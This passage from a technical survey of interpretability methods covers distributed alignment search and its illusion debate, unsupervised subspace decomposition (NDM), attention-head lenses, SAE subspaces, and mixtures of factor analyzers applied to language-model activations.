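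The table gives the average share of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred "John" on average after the swap.

| Part swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

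In the MLP, swapping the activation along the DAS direction had a large effect, although swapping the whole activation produced none of the intended effect. Most of the DAS direction's effect disappeared when its disconnected part was removed. In the residual stream, all three swaps worked, and the DAS direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects how later attention heads choose between the two names. So DAS can find a direction that the model uses if it searches in the right part of the network.

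The researchers tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and templates, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The same pattern appeared with facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Swapping activations along one direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, but swapping the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

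### The reply, and what each side established

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including several of DAS's developers, argued that sensible explanations would also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argued that the illusions found in real models were artefacts of how the subspaces had been trained and evaluated.

A toy network in Makelov and colleagues' own paper shows why the definition is a problem. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. Swapping the third entry changes the output to the source's value, as we would expect. Swapping along (1, 1, 0) has the same effect, but this direction combines the disconnected first entry with the dormant second entry, so it looks like an illusion.

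However, we can describe the same network with different perpendicular axes, along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). The activation varies along (1, −1, 2), but the output doesn't depend on that direction. The output does depend on (−1, 1, 1), but the activation never varies along it. The original third entry, (0, 0, 1), is one third of the sum of these two directions, so it now looks like the illusion, while (1, 1, 0) looks genuine.

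Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry. They answer that in a real transformer the equivalent change of axes would have to mix the MLP's entries with those of the residual stream, which are separate components. This is reasonable, but it makes the verdict depend partly on which components we treat as separate.

The reply is therefore right that a disconnected part isn't enough to discredit a direction. The comparison with the whole MLP is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes within the MLP. The MLP as a whole passes on almost no information about the name's position, even if it contains two real representations of that position whose effects cancel. The success with random weights also makes it unlikely that training created such a pair. Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful swap, even on new sentences, doesn't prove that the model normally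 uses the subspace, but they didn't show that most subspaces found by DAS are illusory.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turned the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, the output's sensitivity to each entry. To first order, swapping along a unit vector d changes the output by (w·d)(d·Δ). Adding these effects over a full set of perpendicular directions gives w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole activation. Swapping one part can therefore have more effect than swapping the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction.

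In the two-entry example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1). Swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by 1 and swapping along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by −1, so the two effects sum to zero. The DAS result includes only the first effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one-dimensional DAS on 90 tasks in 14 models, starting with the last activation before the output. Swapping this whole activation has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt, which sets a natural upper limit on what the model passes on. With the usual cross-entropy loss, DAS exceeded this limit in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the limit, depending on the model. When they instead penalised the squared distance from the limit, DAS started from the same initial directions but typically ended within about 3% of the limit, so the excess came mainly from the training objective.

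For tasks with two possible answers, swapping a subspace can have at most (1 + 1/cos θ)/2 times the effect of swapping the whole activation, where θ is the angle between the average change in the activation and the direction that the output depends on. The median angle was 79.7°, which gives a factor of about 3.3.

In the earlier layers of six small models, swapping the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. In one film-review task, swapping the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while swapping only the DAS direction had 86%. Much of the extra effect arose because the DAS swap increased later tokens' attention to the edited token.

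These results change how we should read benchmark scores. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, DAS's median score is two to three times that of swapping the whole activation, and Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute this to the same excess. The excess remains on held-out prompts. On RAVEL's test prompts, DAS exceeded the limit in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. Accuracy scores such as IIA can hide the problem, because once the whole swap produces the expected answer, any extra effect leaves the score unchanged. DAS ranks first on MIB, which shows that it is good at producing the expected answers, but a method with a lower score might be better at finding what the model uses.

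### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS uses a rotation, so it can find only variables that occupy a linear subspace. A more flexible map could find variables that the network encodes non-linearly. But allowing the map to be any invertible function makes the test almost meaningless. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any network that solves a task would then match any algorithm for that task perfectly.

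One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations, so that no layer loses information about the input. Another is that, at each layer, every answer can be produced by some activation. The set of inputs must also be countable, as it is for text, and the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

The proof uses the map as a lookup table. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can store the value of the algorithm's variable in one coordinate and a record of the input in the others. A swap then creates combinations that no input produces. In the task with four objects, for example, the variable might be "different" while the record still belongs to an input whose first two objects match. The map has to turn each such combination back into an activation, and any activation will do if it makes the network give the answer the algorithm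 predicts. There are only countably many combinations but uncountably many activations that lead to each answer, so every combination can have its own activation. The match is perfect because the map itself computes the variable and is built to produce activations that give the algorithm's answers.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be learned. On the task with four objects, linear maps scored much worse in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, which might suggest that the third layer no longer represents the comparisons. But a non-linear map, built from a reversible neural network, scored almost perfectly in every layer. It even scored above 80% on a network with random weights. In practice, though, every map scored about 50% for an algorithm that began by copying the first object, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their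 non-linear map.

They then studied the task of choosing between two names, using Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They also matched it, somewhat less accurately, to the two smallest models after training, although these models never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout the model's training.

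One response is to allow only linear maps, a restriction that Sutter and colleagues find intuitive but say they can't justify formally. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy during training, so it seemed to reflect something the model had learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also learn part of the task themselves. A linear map will also miss any variable that the network encodes non-linearly.

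Another response is to require that the map work on new inputs. The theorem only guarantees that a perfect map exists, and that map could be a lookup table, which may not generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested their non-linear map on different sets of names, its score was low. This requirement would rule out memorised matches but not the dormant pathway in GPT-2 Small, which worked on new names and templates.

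Some checks developed for probes also apply to swaps. Researchers can fit the map to a control task with arbitrary labels, or report how the score changes with the map's complexity. They can also repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, where a high score can't reflect anything the network learned.

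## Splitting activation space into subspaces without labels

Distributed alignment search can find a variable's subspace only after someone has proposed the variable and worked out how changing it should affect the model's answers. Estimating or erasing a concept also requires labelled texts. Nobody can list every concept a language model represents, so these methods miss any that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels, but their dictionaries are flat lists. If one direction is active after "John" and another after "Mary", nothing in the list shows that both record the previous word.

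In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) looked for such groupings across a whole activation space at once. Their method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), divides the space into perpendicular subspaces using only activations from ordinary text.

### Features that exclude each other

NDM relies on many features being mutually exclusive. The previous word can't be both "John" and "Mary", so a network can pack the directions for all possible previous words into a few dimensions with little risk of confusion. The topic of the text varies separately from the previous word, and both are present at once, so their directions would interfere if they overlapped. Huang and Hahn therefore expect each group of mutually exclusive features to have its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

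One test of this idea used a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 numbers and then reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20. Each group had one active feature, chosen at random, 75% of the time and none the rest of the time. After training, the directions representing features in the same group overlapped, but every direction in one group was perpendicular to every direction in the other. The separation was weaker when each group was active only 25% of the time, because features from different groups then rarely occurred together.

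### How neighbour distance minimisation works

NDM learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the activations without changing the distances between them. It then cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks, such as coordinates 1 to 32 and 33 to 64. Within each block, it finds each activation's nearest neighbour. The loss is the average distance to these neighbours, summed over the blocks, and gradient descent adjusts R to reduce it.

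Suppose there are four activations, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first entry represents whether a noun is singular or plural and the second whether a verb is past or present. If each entry is its own block, every activation has a neighbour at distance 0 in each block, so the loss is 0. If we first rotate the activations by 45°, the values in each block become √2, 0, 0 and −√2. The two activations at 0 have a neighbour at distance 0, but the other two are √2 from their nearest neighbour. The average distance is therefore 0.71 in each block, and the loss is 1.41. The loss is higher because each rotated block mixes the two variables, which spreads out its values.

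The rotated blocks also share information. If one coordinate is √2, the other must be 0. Mutual information measures how much we learn about one block from the other, and we can calculate it from entropy, which measures how uncertain a value is. The original entries each have an entropy of 1 bit, which adds up to the 2 bits needed to identify one of four activations. The rotated coordinates each have 1.5 bits, or 3 in total, which is 1 bit more than needed, so they share 1 bit.

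A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so lowering the sum of the blocks' entropies must reduce the information they share. Nearest-neighbour distances are a rough guide to entropy, since points that crowd together are easier to predict. But NDM's loss tracks entropy only loosely, because it omits two steps of the standard estimator, which takes the logarithm of each distance and multiplies the average by the block's dimension. The method also needs activations that clump or line up, because all rotations of a round Gaussian cloud are equally good.

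Gradient descent can't choose block sizes, so NDM starts with many small blocks. Periodically, it estimates the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divides it by the pair's total number of dimensions. It merges pairs that score above a threshold, continues training R, and stops when no pair exceeds the threshold. On the network with 40 features, NDM started with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with two six-dimensional blocks, each depending on only one group of features. With 400 features in four groups, it ended with five blocks because R got stuck in a solution that didn't fully separate the groups.

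### Blocks in GPT-2

Huang and Hahn applied NDM to four layers of GPT-2 Small, starting with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions in each layer and ending with 11 to 13. They then ran five tests based on tasks whose workings other researchers had already traced. Four used the task with John and Mary. The fifth used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32.

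Each test replaced one block at a time with its value from a prompt that differed in a single variable. If NDM has isolated that variable, one block should account for most of the effect. The results matched this prediction when the other prompt had 1701 instead of 1732. Replacing one block of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points, and replacing any other block lowered it by no more than 5.4.

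Huang and Hahn summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality often applied to incomes. It is 0 if all blocks have equal effects and close to 1 if one block has the entire effect. They consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. A large block could produce a high score just by containing a little information about everything, so they also divided each effect by the block's dimension and by its variance. The table shows averages over the five tests.

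| How the space was divided | Effect | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Groups of SAE directions | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components (better of two orderings) | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

NDM and the groups of SAE directions concentrated the effect in one block about equally well. NDM did better overall because its blocks for these variables were smaller or had less variance, which suggests they contained less unrelated information.

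The overall score of 0.71 is probably a little too high, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings, which scored between 0.52 and 0.71, and reported the best one. They chose the settings for the SAE groups in the same way. Training NDM needs no labels, but choosing its settings this way requires tasks that someone already understands.

To interpret a block, the researchers looked for other tokens with similar activations in that block. Of the 11 blocks at layer 4, five encoded the most recent tokens in slightly different ways, and four others encoded the previous token, repetition, position in the text and topic, respectively. The other two had no clear meaning. A block can matter even when its meaning is unclear. In one block at layer 8, nearly all activations pointed the same way, so comparing texts revealed little, but this block had the largest effect in the test of the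 repeated name's position.

### Recalling and copying in larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to one layer each of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. They wrote prompts that contain a falsehood, "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and end with the incomplete sentence "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training. Qwen copied about 60% of the time.

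Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name leaves the model with nothing to recall. When the researchers swapped in one 256-dimensional block from such prompts, Qwen copied every time. Replacing only the first mention disrupts copying, but swapping in the same block from those prompts did not change how often Qwen recalled the answer. A different, 64-dimensional block affected copying but not recall. Some of Gemma's blocks were similarly selective, whereas blocks from random rotations or principal components tended to affect both. Huang and Hahn note that the blocks might not contain the facts themselves but something that supports recall or copying, such as a signal that the name has appeared before.

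These swaps are less likely to activate a dormant pathway than those from distributed alignment search. In the earlier two-entry example, the misleading diagonal direction combines an entry that varies and one that stays constant. Splitting the space along the diagonals would give two blocks that predict each other perfectly, so NDM would split along the original axes instead.

The preference for independent blocks also limits what NDM can separate. Huang and Hahn did not use the RAVEL benchmark as designed because a city's country and continent share so much information that NDM might merge them. It might also merge gender and profession if they were as strongly linked in its training text as they are in the labelled biographies. Training NDM on a different collection of web text lowered the best GPT-2 score from 0.71 to 0.61.

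NDM also assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular. Because its blocks start with 32 dimensions each, it can't isolate a variable that needs only one or two. Smaller starting blocks might help, but Huang and Hahn had too little computing power to test them thoroughly. Processing one layer already took about two hours for GPT-2 and eight for each larger model on one high-end graphics processor.

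### Subspaces from attention heads

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses Llama-2-7b's weights to find subspaces of its activation space. In each attention head, a matrix V compresses one token's activation from 4,096 numbers to 128, and a matrix O expands the result back to 4,096 to produce an update for another token. Their product, OV, therefore determines what information the head can pass on.

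Some attention heads, called token induction heads, copy exact tokens from earlier in the text. Others, which *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) calls concept induction heads, copy meanings. The paper identifies them by their ability to copy concepts that span several tokens. Feucht and colleagues summed the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads to get a "concept lens", and did the same with token heads to get a "token lens". Multiplying an activation by one of these matrices mainly keeps the information those heads would copy.

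Feucht and colleagues tested the concept lens and the token lens on word analogies. They ran each word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and recorded the activation at the word's last token. They then used these activations to calculate, for example, "Athens" − "Greece" + "China", and checked whether "Beijing" was closer to the result than any other word in the task. With the raw activations, the nearest word was the right capital in 47% of cases. Applying the concept lens first raised accuracy to 80%, about as high as when the researchers gave the model five examples and asked it directly. On analogies such as "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing", the token lens raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%.

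Adding up the OV matrices of all the model's heads, instead of only the selected ones, worked less well on most tasks, but at least as well on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. Analogies between singular and plural nouns worked with both lenses. Analogies between verb forms such as "search" and "searches" worked only with the token lens, perhaps because they involve grammatical agreement more than meaning.

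Each lens is a sum of 80 OV matrices, which can retain all 4,096 dimensions and stretches some directions more than others, so it is not strictly a projection. But when Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 most amplified directions, accuracy hardly changed, so the useful information seems to lie in a smaller subspace.

Some relations can't be represented by adding the same vector to every word. For opposites, the same vector would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and back again, so it would have to be zero. A single vector also can't connect every word to its first letter, because many words share the same first letter.

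The method needs no labels for capitals or verb forms, but someone has to design copying tests to find the heads, and it gives only two subspaces rather than dividing the whole space. The analogies show that information can be read through the lenses, but not that editing it would change one relation without affecting the others. Feucht and colleagues speculate that later layers do similar arithmetic in the concept heads' output, which swap experiments could test.

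### Grouping directions after training

An SAE's directions can also be sorted into subspaces after training. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) explains why this is often necessary. Suppose a feature fills a circle of radius 1 and the SAE can use only one direction at a time. The SAE needs 16 directions to get within 0.1 of every point on the circle, even if coefficients can be negative, and 158 to get within 0.01. Two perpendicular directions can reproduce every point exactly if both can be active together.

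Even then, the usual penalty on the total size of the coefficients favours extra directions. A unit vector halfway between two perpendicular directions has a coefficient of 0.71 on each, for a total of 1.41. With an extra direction pointing straight at it, the total is only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi instead train the SAE with whole subspaces rather than single directions. In Mistral-7B, one of these subspaces contained a complete ring of months. In GPT-2, the method predicted members of a category better from a few coordinates, but it reconstructed activations less accurately.

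For the comparison in the table, Huang and Hahn adapted the method of Engels and colleagues. They grouped the directions of an existing SAE by angle and extracted a subspace from each group in turn. Each group could use only the dimensions that earlier groups had left, so the result depends on the order of the groups. Grouping by angle can also fail to put directions from the same curve together, as with the weekdays.

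*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) used k-subspace clustering, which works like k-means but fits a small subspace to each group instead of a centre. Levinson applied this to 16,384 SAE directions from Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups whose activations seemed to form a triangle or tetrahedron. Such a shape might represent the model's uncertainty between several possibilities, with one at each corner. But it could also appear if each direction covered a different part of the space.

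To distinguish these explanations, Levinson tested whether an activation's position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single direction did. Position predicted better in five of the 13 groups, either near the corners or in the interior, and in none of three random groups that had passed the same initial screening. The steering results were less conclusive. Four of the five groups didn't qualify for the steering test because another language model couldn't recognise texts from enough of their corners. The fifth, which seems to represent grammatical person, got the highest steering score, 0.419, but one random group scored 0.358. In the fifth group's interior, the best single direction also predicted next-token probabilities better than position did. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

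### Complete decompositions in late 2026

A complete explanation of a model would describe both its activation subspaces and how the subspaces at one layer affect those at the next. Huang and Hahn hope to read these connections from the weights. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) warn in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that large weights can connect components that never interact on real text, so researchers would also need to check which connections the model uses.

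By late 2026, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shifted their focus away from complete accounts of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that Anthropic's team had long aimed to break models down into understandable components but now concentrates more on work that could help AI safety within 18 months. The team changed its focus partly because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make problems harder to catch from their outputs, and partly because there is a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

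*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, introduces an alternative that uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The method produces readable explanations without labels, but doesn't by itself show which part of the activation corresponds to which part of the description.

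Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about complete accounts and doubts that they require a learned decomposition. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. Early work found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image model. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

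This argument concerns neurons, but NDM works on the residual stream. The architecture gives the stream's individual coordinates no special role, though they may acquire one in training. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Huang and Hahn found that dividing the original coordinates into blocks, without rotating them, produced many nearly independent blocks. NDM's rotation reduced the remaining dependence further.

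## Grouping activations into clusters with their own local directions

Neighbour distance minimisation divides activation space into subspaces and uses the same subspaces for every activation. But directions that separate film genres may be useless for describing an activation from a text about heart surgery. Other methods first sort the activations into clusters, and some then look for directions within each cluster.

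### Clusters of image patches and words

To use Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors, a user has to think of a concept, such as stripes, and collect pictures of it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) uses clustering to find the pictures instead. Its method, ACE, takes 50 photographs of one class, such as police vans, and cuts each into patches at three levels of detail. It runs every patch through an image classifier and uses k-means to group the activations from a late layer into 25 clusters. It keeps the 40 patches nearest to each cluster's centre and drops clusters that are very small or come from only a few photographs. Each remaining cluster is a candidate concept, and ACE scores its importance with Kim and colleagues' method.

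People found the clusters coherent. When 30 participants were asked to pick the odd one out of six images, they were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with concepts labelled by hand. The clusters also revealed concepts that a user might not have thought to test. For basketball photographs, the most important cluster showed players' jerseys rather than the ball. But ACE sometimes split what looked like one concept. For example, it returned separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny sea, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network treats these differently.

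Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, applied the idea to language, using the activations of about 210,000 words from news articles. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with each point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters. They stopped at 1,000 clusters. Three people examined 279 clusters from BERT's last layer and judged 87% of them meaningful. Many were finer than the usual linguistic categories. For example, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and the cluster it would have merged with next contained decimals used for sums of money. Only 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech. Some reflected stereotypes, such as one that grouped "aunt" and "granny" with "maid" and "housekeeper", even where the sentence did not indicate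 anyone's gender.

Hierarchical clustering needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 activations, and memory use grows with the square of the number of activations. K-means can handle far more activations, but Yu, Garg and colleagues warn in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) that its clusters may be less coherent. They propose learning a fixed list of concept vectors from the activations, which takes about the same computational resources as k-means.

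### What a centroid leaves out

K-means describes an activation only by its nearest centroid. If one cluster contains every use of the word "National", then its uses in "National League" and "National Museum" get the same description. To recover such differences, we need to know how activations vary within the cluster.

Dalili and Mahdavi sorted activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 256 clusters with k-means and kept 16 principal components in each. They then rebuilt each new activation from up to 16 of these local subspaces, and so from at most 256 directions. This captured 84.0% of the variance, compared with 74.5% for the first 256 principal components of the whole dataset. Part of the advantage comes from choosing directions separately for each activation, which would help somewhat with any data.

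K-means also ignores the shapes of clusters, so it can assign an activation to the cluster with the nearest centre even when a more distant cluster fits better because it is stretched in the activation's direction. For this reason, in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, Ghahramani and Hinton (1996) argued for finding clusters and their local directions together, since each affects the other.

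### The mixture of factor analyzers

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted Ghahramani and Hinton's model to the activations of language models. It treats each activation x as if the following process had produced it:

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

The process picks a cluster k with probability πₖ and starts at its centroid, μₖ. It then draws a few latent coordinates, z, from independent standard normal distributions. The matrix Wₖ converts these coordinates into an offset from the centroid. Its columns, called loadings, span the cluster's local subspace. The process then adds independent noise to every entry, with variances given by a diagonal matrix Ψ that all clusters share.

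The activations in cluster k therefore form a Gaussian with mean μₖ and covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ. Storing Wₖ and Ψ takes much less space than storing a full covariance matrix. For Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, a full matrix would take about 2.7 million numbers per cluster, whereas ten loadings take 23,040.

Training starts with centroids from k-means, equal cluster probabilities, random loadings and a noise variance of 1. Gradient descent then adjusts all of these to make the training activations as probable as possible under the model, by maximising the average of log Σₖ πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ), where N is the density of a Gaussian. Shafran and colleagues also tried initialising the centroids with random numbers, which left them bunched together, and with randomly chosen activations. Both gave a worse fit than k-means.

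An activation x can belong partly to several clusters. By Bayes' rule, cluster k's share of x, called its responsibility, is πₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all clusters.

Suppose two clusters are equally common, and each has one loading and noise of variance 1. Cluster A has centroid (0, 0) and W = (0, 2), so its variance is 1 horizontally and 5 vertically. Cluster B has centroid (0.5, 4) and W = (2, 0), so its variance is 5 horizontally and 1 vertically. The activation (0.5, 2) is 2.06 from A's centroid and 2 from B's, so k-means would assign it to B. But vertically, it is two standard deviations from B's centroid and less than one from A's. The densities of A and B at this point are in the ratio e^(−0.525) to e^(−2), so A's responsibility is 0.81.

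### Location and local variation

Once we know the cluster, we can split the activation into a centroid and an offset. The best estimate of the latent coordinates is

ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹WᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μ)

and the offset is Wẑ. For cluster A, W = (0, 2) and x − μ = (0.5, 2). Since the noise has variance 1, Ψ drops out. WᵀW is 4, and Wᵀ(x − μ) is also 4, so ẑ = 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8. The offset is (0, 1.6). The vertical distance of 2 shrinks to 1.6 because noise accounts for one fifth of the cluster's vertical variance. The model treats the remaining (0.5, 0.4) as noise.

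The centroid gives the activation's location in activation space, and the offset describes how the activation differs from others nearby. In one Llama cluster for the token "National", moving an activation towards the centroid made words such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum" more likely. Moving it along one loading made "League" and "Football" more likely, and moving it along another did the same for "Commission" and "Congress".

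We should be careful about giving such meanings to single loadings. Suppose a cluster has the loadings (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). If we replace them with (√2, √2, 0) and (√2, −√2, 0), WWᵀ stays the same, so every activation is exactly as probable as before. The same is true for any rotation of the latent coordinates, so training does not favor one over another. But both pairs of loadings span the same plane, so we can estimate the plane from the data. If sports and politics lie far apart in that plane, they remain far apart whichever axes we choose. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and offer their examples of single loadings only as qualitative evidence.

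Whether a difference counts as location or local variation also depends on the number of clusters. Monday and Tuesday differ in offset if one cluster contains all seven weekdays, but in location if each day has its own cluster.

### Narrow and broad clusters

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures, three at each of two layers in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The three mixtures at each layer had 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 clusters, with ten loadings per cluster. They fitted each mixture to 100 million activations from The Pile, a large collection of text.

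Some clusters were narrow, covering a single token or phrase pattern such as "National", while others covered a broad topic such as film genres or emotions. Using more clusters made more of them narrow, especially in Gemma. In Llama, most stayed broad even with 32,000 clusters, so Llama's activations seem to group more by meaning and Gemma's more by token.

The language model GPT-5-mini labelled each cluster as broad or narrow, and its labels matched people's on all 29 clusters that people also labelled. It also labelled the loadings as semantic or syntactic, where syntactic covers features of form such as capital letters and punctuation. Broad clusters had more semantic loadings, and narrow clusters had more syntactic ones. This result is less certain because people agreed only weakly about the loadings, with an average kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

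A topic often spans several clusters. In Llama, separate clusters for happiness, surprise and other feelings lay close together. GPT-5-mini compared 670 clusters from the 8,000-cluster mixtures with their three nearest neighbours. At least one neighbour shared the cluster's theme for 61% of clusters, at least two did for 36%, and all three did for 20%. The paper gives no figure for randomly chosen clusters, but chance matches should be rare among themes as varied as American cities and internal organs. Because 39% of clusters had no neighbour with the same theme, collecting the nearest clusters won't reliably gather a whole concept.

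### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

An SAE splits an activation into many parts, while the mixture uses mainly one centroid and one offset. Shafran and colleagues compared how interpretable these parts are by decomposing 50 activations with each method. They divided the total length of the parts judged interpretable by the total length of all parts. This share averaged 0.96 for the mixture and 0.29 for SAEs.

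The two methods were tested differently, however. For SAEs, a language model judged whether the published description of each active direction fitted the token and its context. For the mixture's offsets, graduate students compared a chosen activation with the nearest and farthest activations in its cluster. They counted the offset as interpretable if the chosen activation and the nearest ones shared a concept that was missing or much weaker in the farthest ones. Only the SAE test relied on written descriptions, so an SAE direction can fail because its description is poor.

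Weighting by length probably also favours the mixture. A centroid includes the average that all activations share, which SAEs usually store in a separate constant that this measure leaves out. If the centroid is four times as long as the offset, an interpretable centroid alone gives a share of 0.8. The experiment is good evidence that the mixture's two parts are usually interpretable, but not that they are three times as interpretable as an SAE's.

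The offsets contain information about activations. When Shafran and colleagues reconstructed activations from Wikipedia text, k-means had 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of a mixture with the same number of clusters. In their results, the largest mixture had lower error than the SAE at two of the four layers, although they write that SAEs had lower error in every setting. At layer 18 of Gemma, for example, the mixture's error was 4.477, compared with 4.595 for the SAE. But the mixture had 352,000 vectors (11 for each of its 32,000 clusters), while Gemma's SAE has about 65,000.

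The mixture is least reliable on activations unlike those in its training data. It still assigns each one to a cluster, even if none fits.

### Locating causal variables

Shafran and colleagues also used two tasks from the MIB benchmark to test whether the mixture's parts isolate variables that the model uses. The variables are a city's continent, language and country in the RAVEL task, and the position of the correct answer in the multiple-choice task.

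For these tests they trained new mixtures on the benchmark's own prompts, with 25 to 250 clusters. They used desiderata-based masking (DBM), which uses the expected answers to learn which features to swap. The PCA and SAE scores in the table also come from using DBM to choose features, while the scores in the DBM column come from applying it to individual entries of the activation. DAS (distributed alignment search) learns the directions as well. The scores are percentages.

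| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
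| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture scored higher than SAEs on all eight tests, but the comparison is uneven. The SAEs were trained on general text, while the mixtures were trained on prompts from the same tasks, and the researchers reported the best of several sizes. DAS outperformed the mixture on six of the eight tests, by more than 10 points on the two tests involving answer position.

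Shafran and colleagues then repeated the Gemma tests but allowed DBM to swap only centroids. The scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, at 86, 64 and 59, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. They conclude that Gemma represents facts about places mainly by which region an activation falls in, while answer position also requires variation within the region.

They also fitted a single factor analyzer, which matched the mixture on RAVEL. It has only one centroid, so any difference between cities must appear in its latent coordinates. The same facts about places can therefore be described as differences between centroids or as variation around a single centroid, and the test with centroids alone can't show which one the language model uses. For answer position, the single factor analyzer scored only 35.0% in Gemma and 34.8% in Llama, so representing that variable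 seems to require both clusters and offsets.

### Steering towards a centroid

A centroid is a place, so the natural way to steer with it is to move the activation part of the way there:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

With x = (3, 1), μ = (5, 6) and α = 0.5, the result is (4, 3.5). Unlike in ordinary steering, the size and direction of the change depend on the starting activation. An offset is a movement, so Shafran and colleagues add it in the usual way, as x + Wv, where v sets how far to move along each loading.

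To test the centroids, they had each model continue the phrase "I think that" while steering it towards one of 250 randomly chosen clusters. Another language model rated the texts from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and for fluency, following the AxBench scoring method. Each cluster's score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best steering strength.

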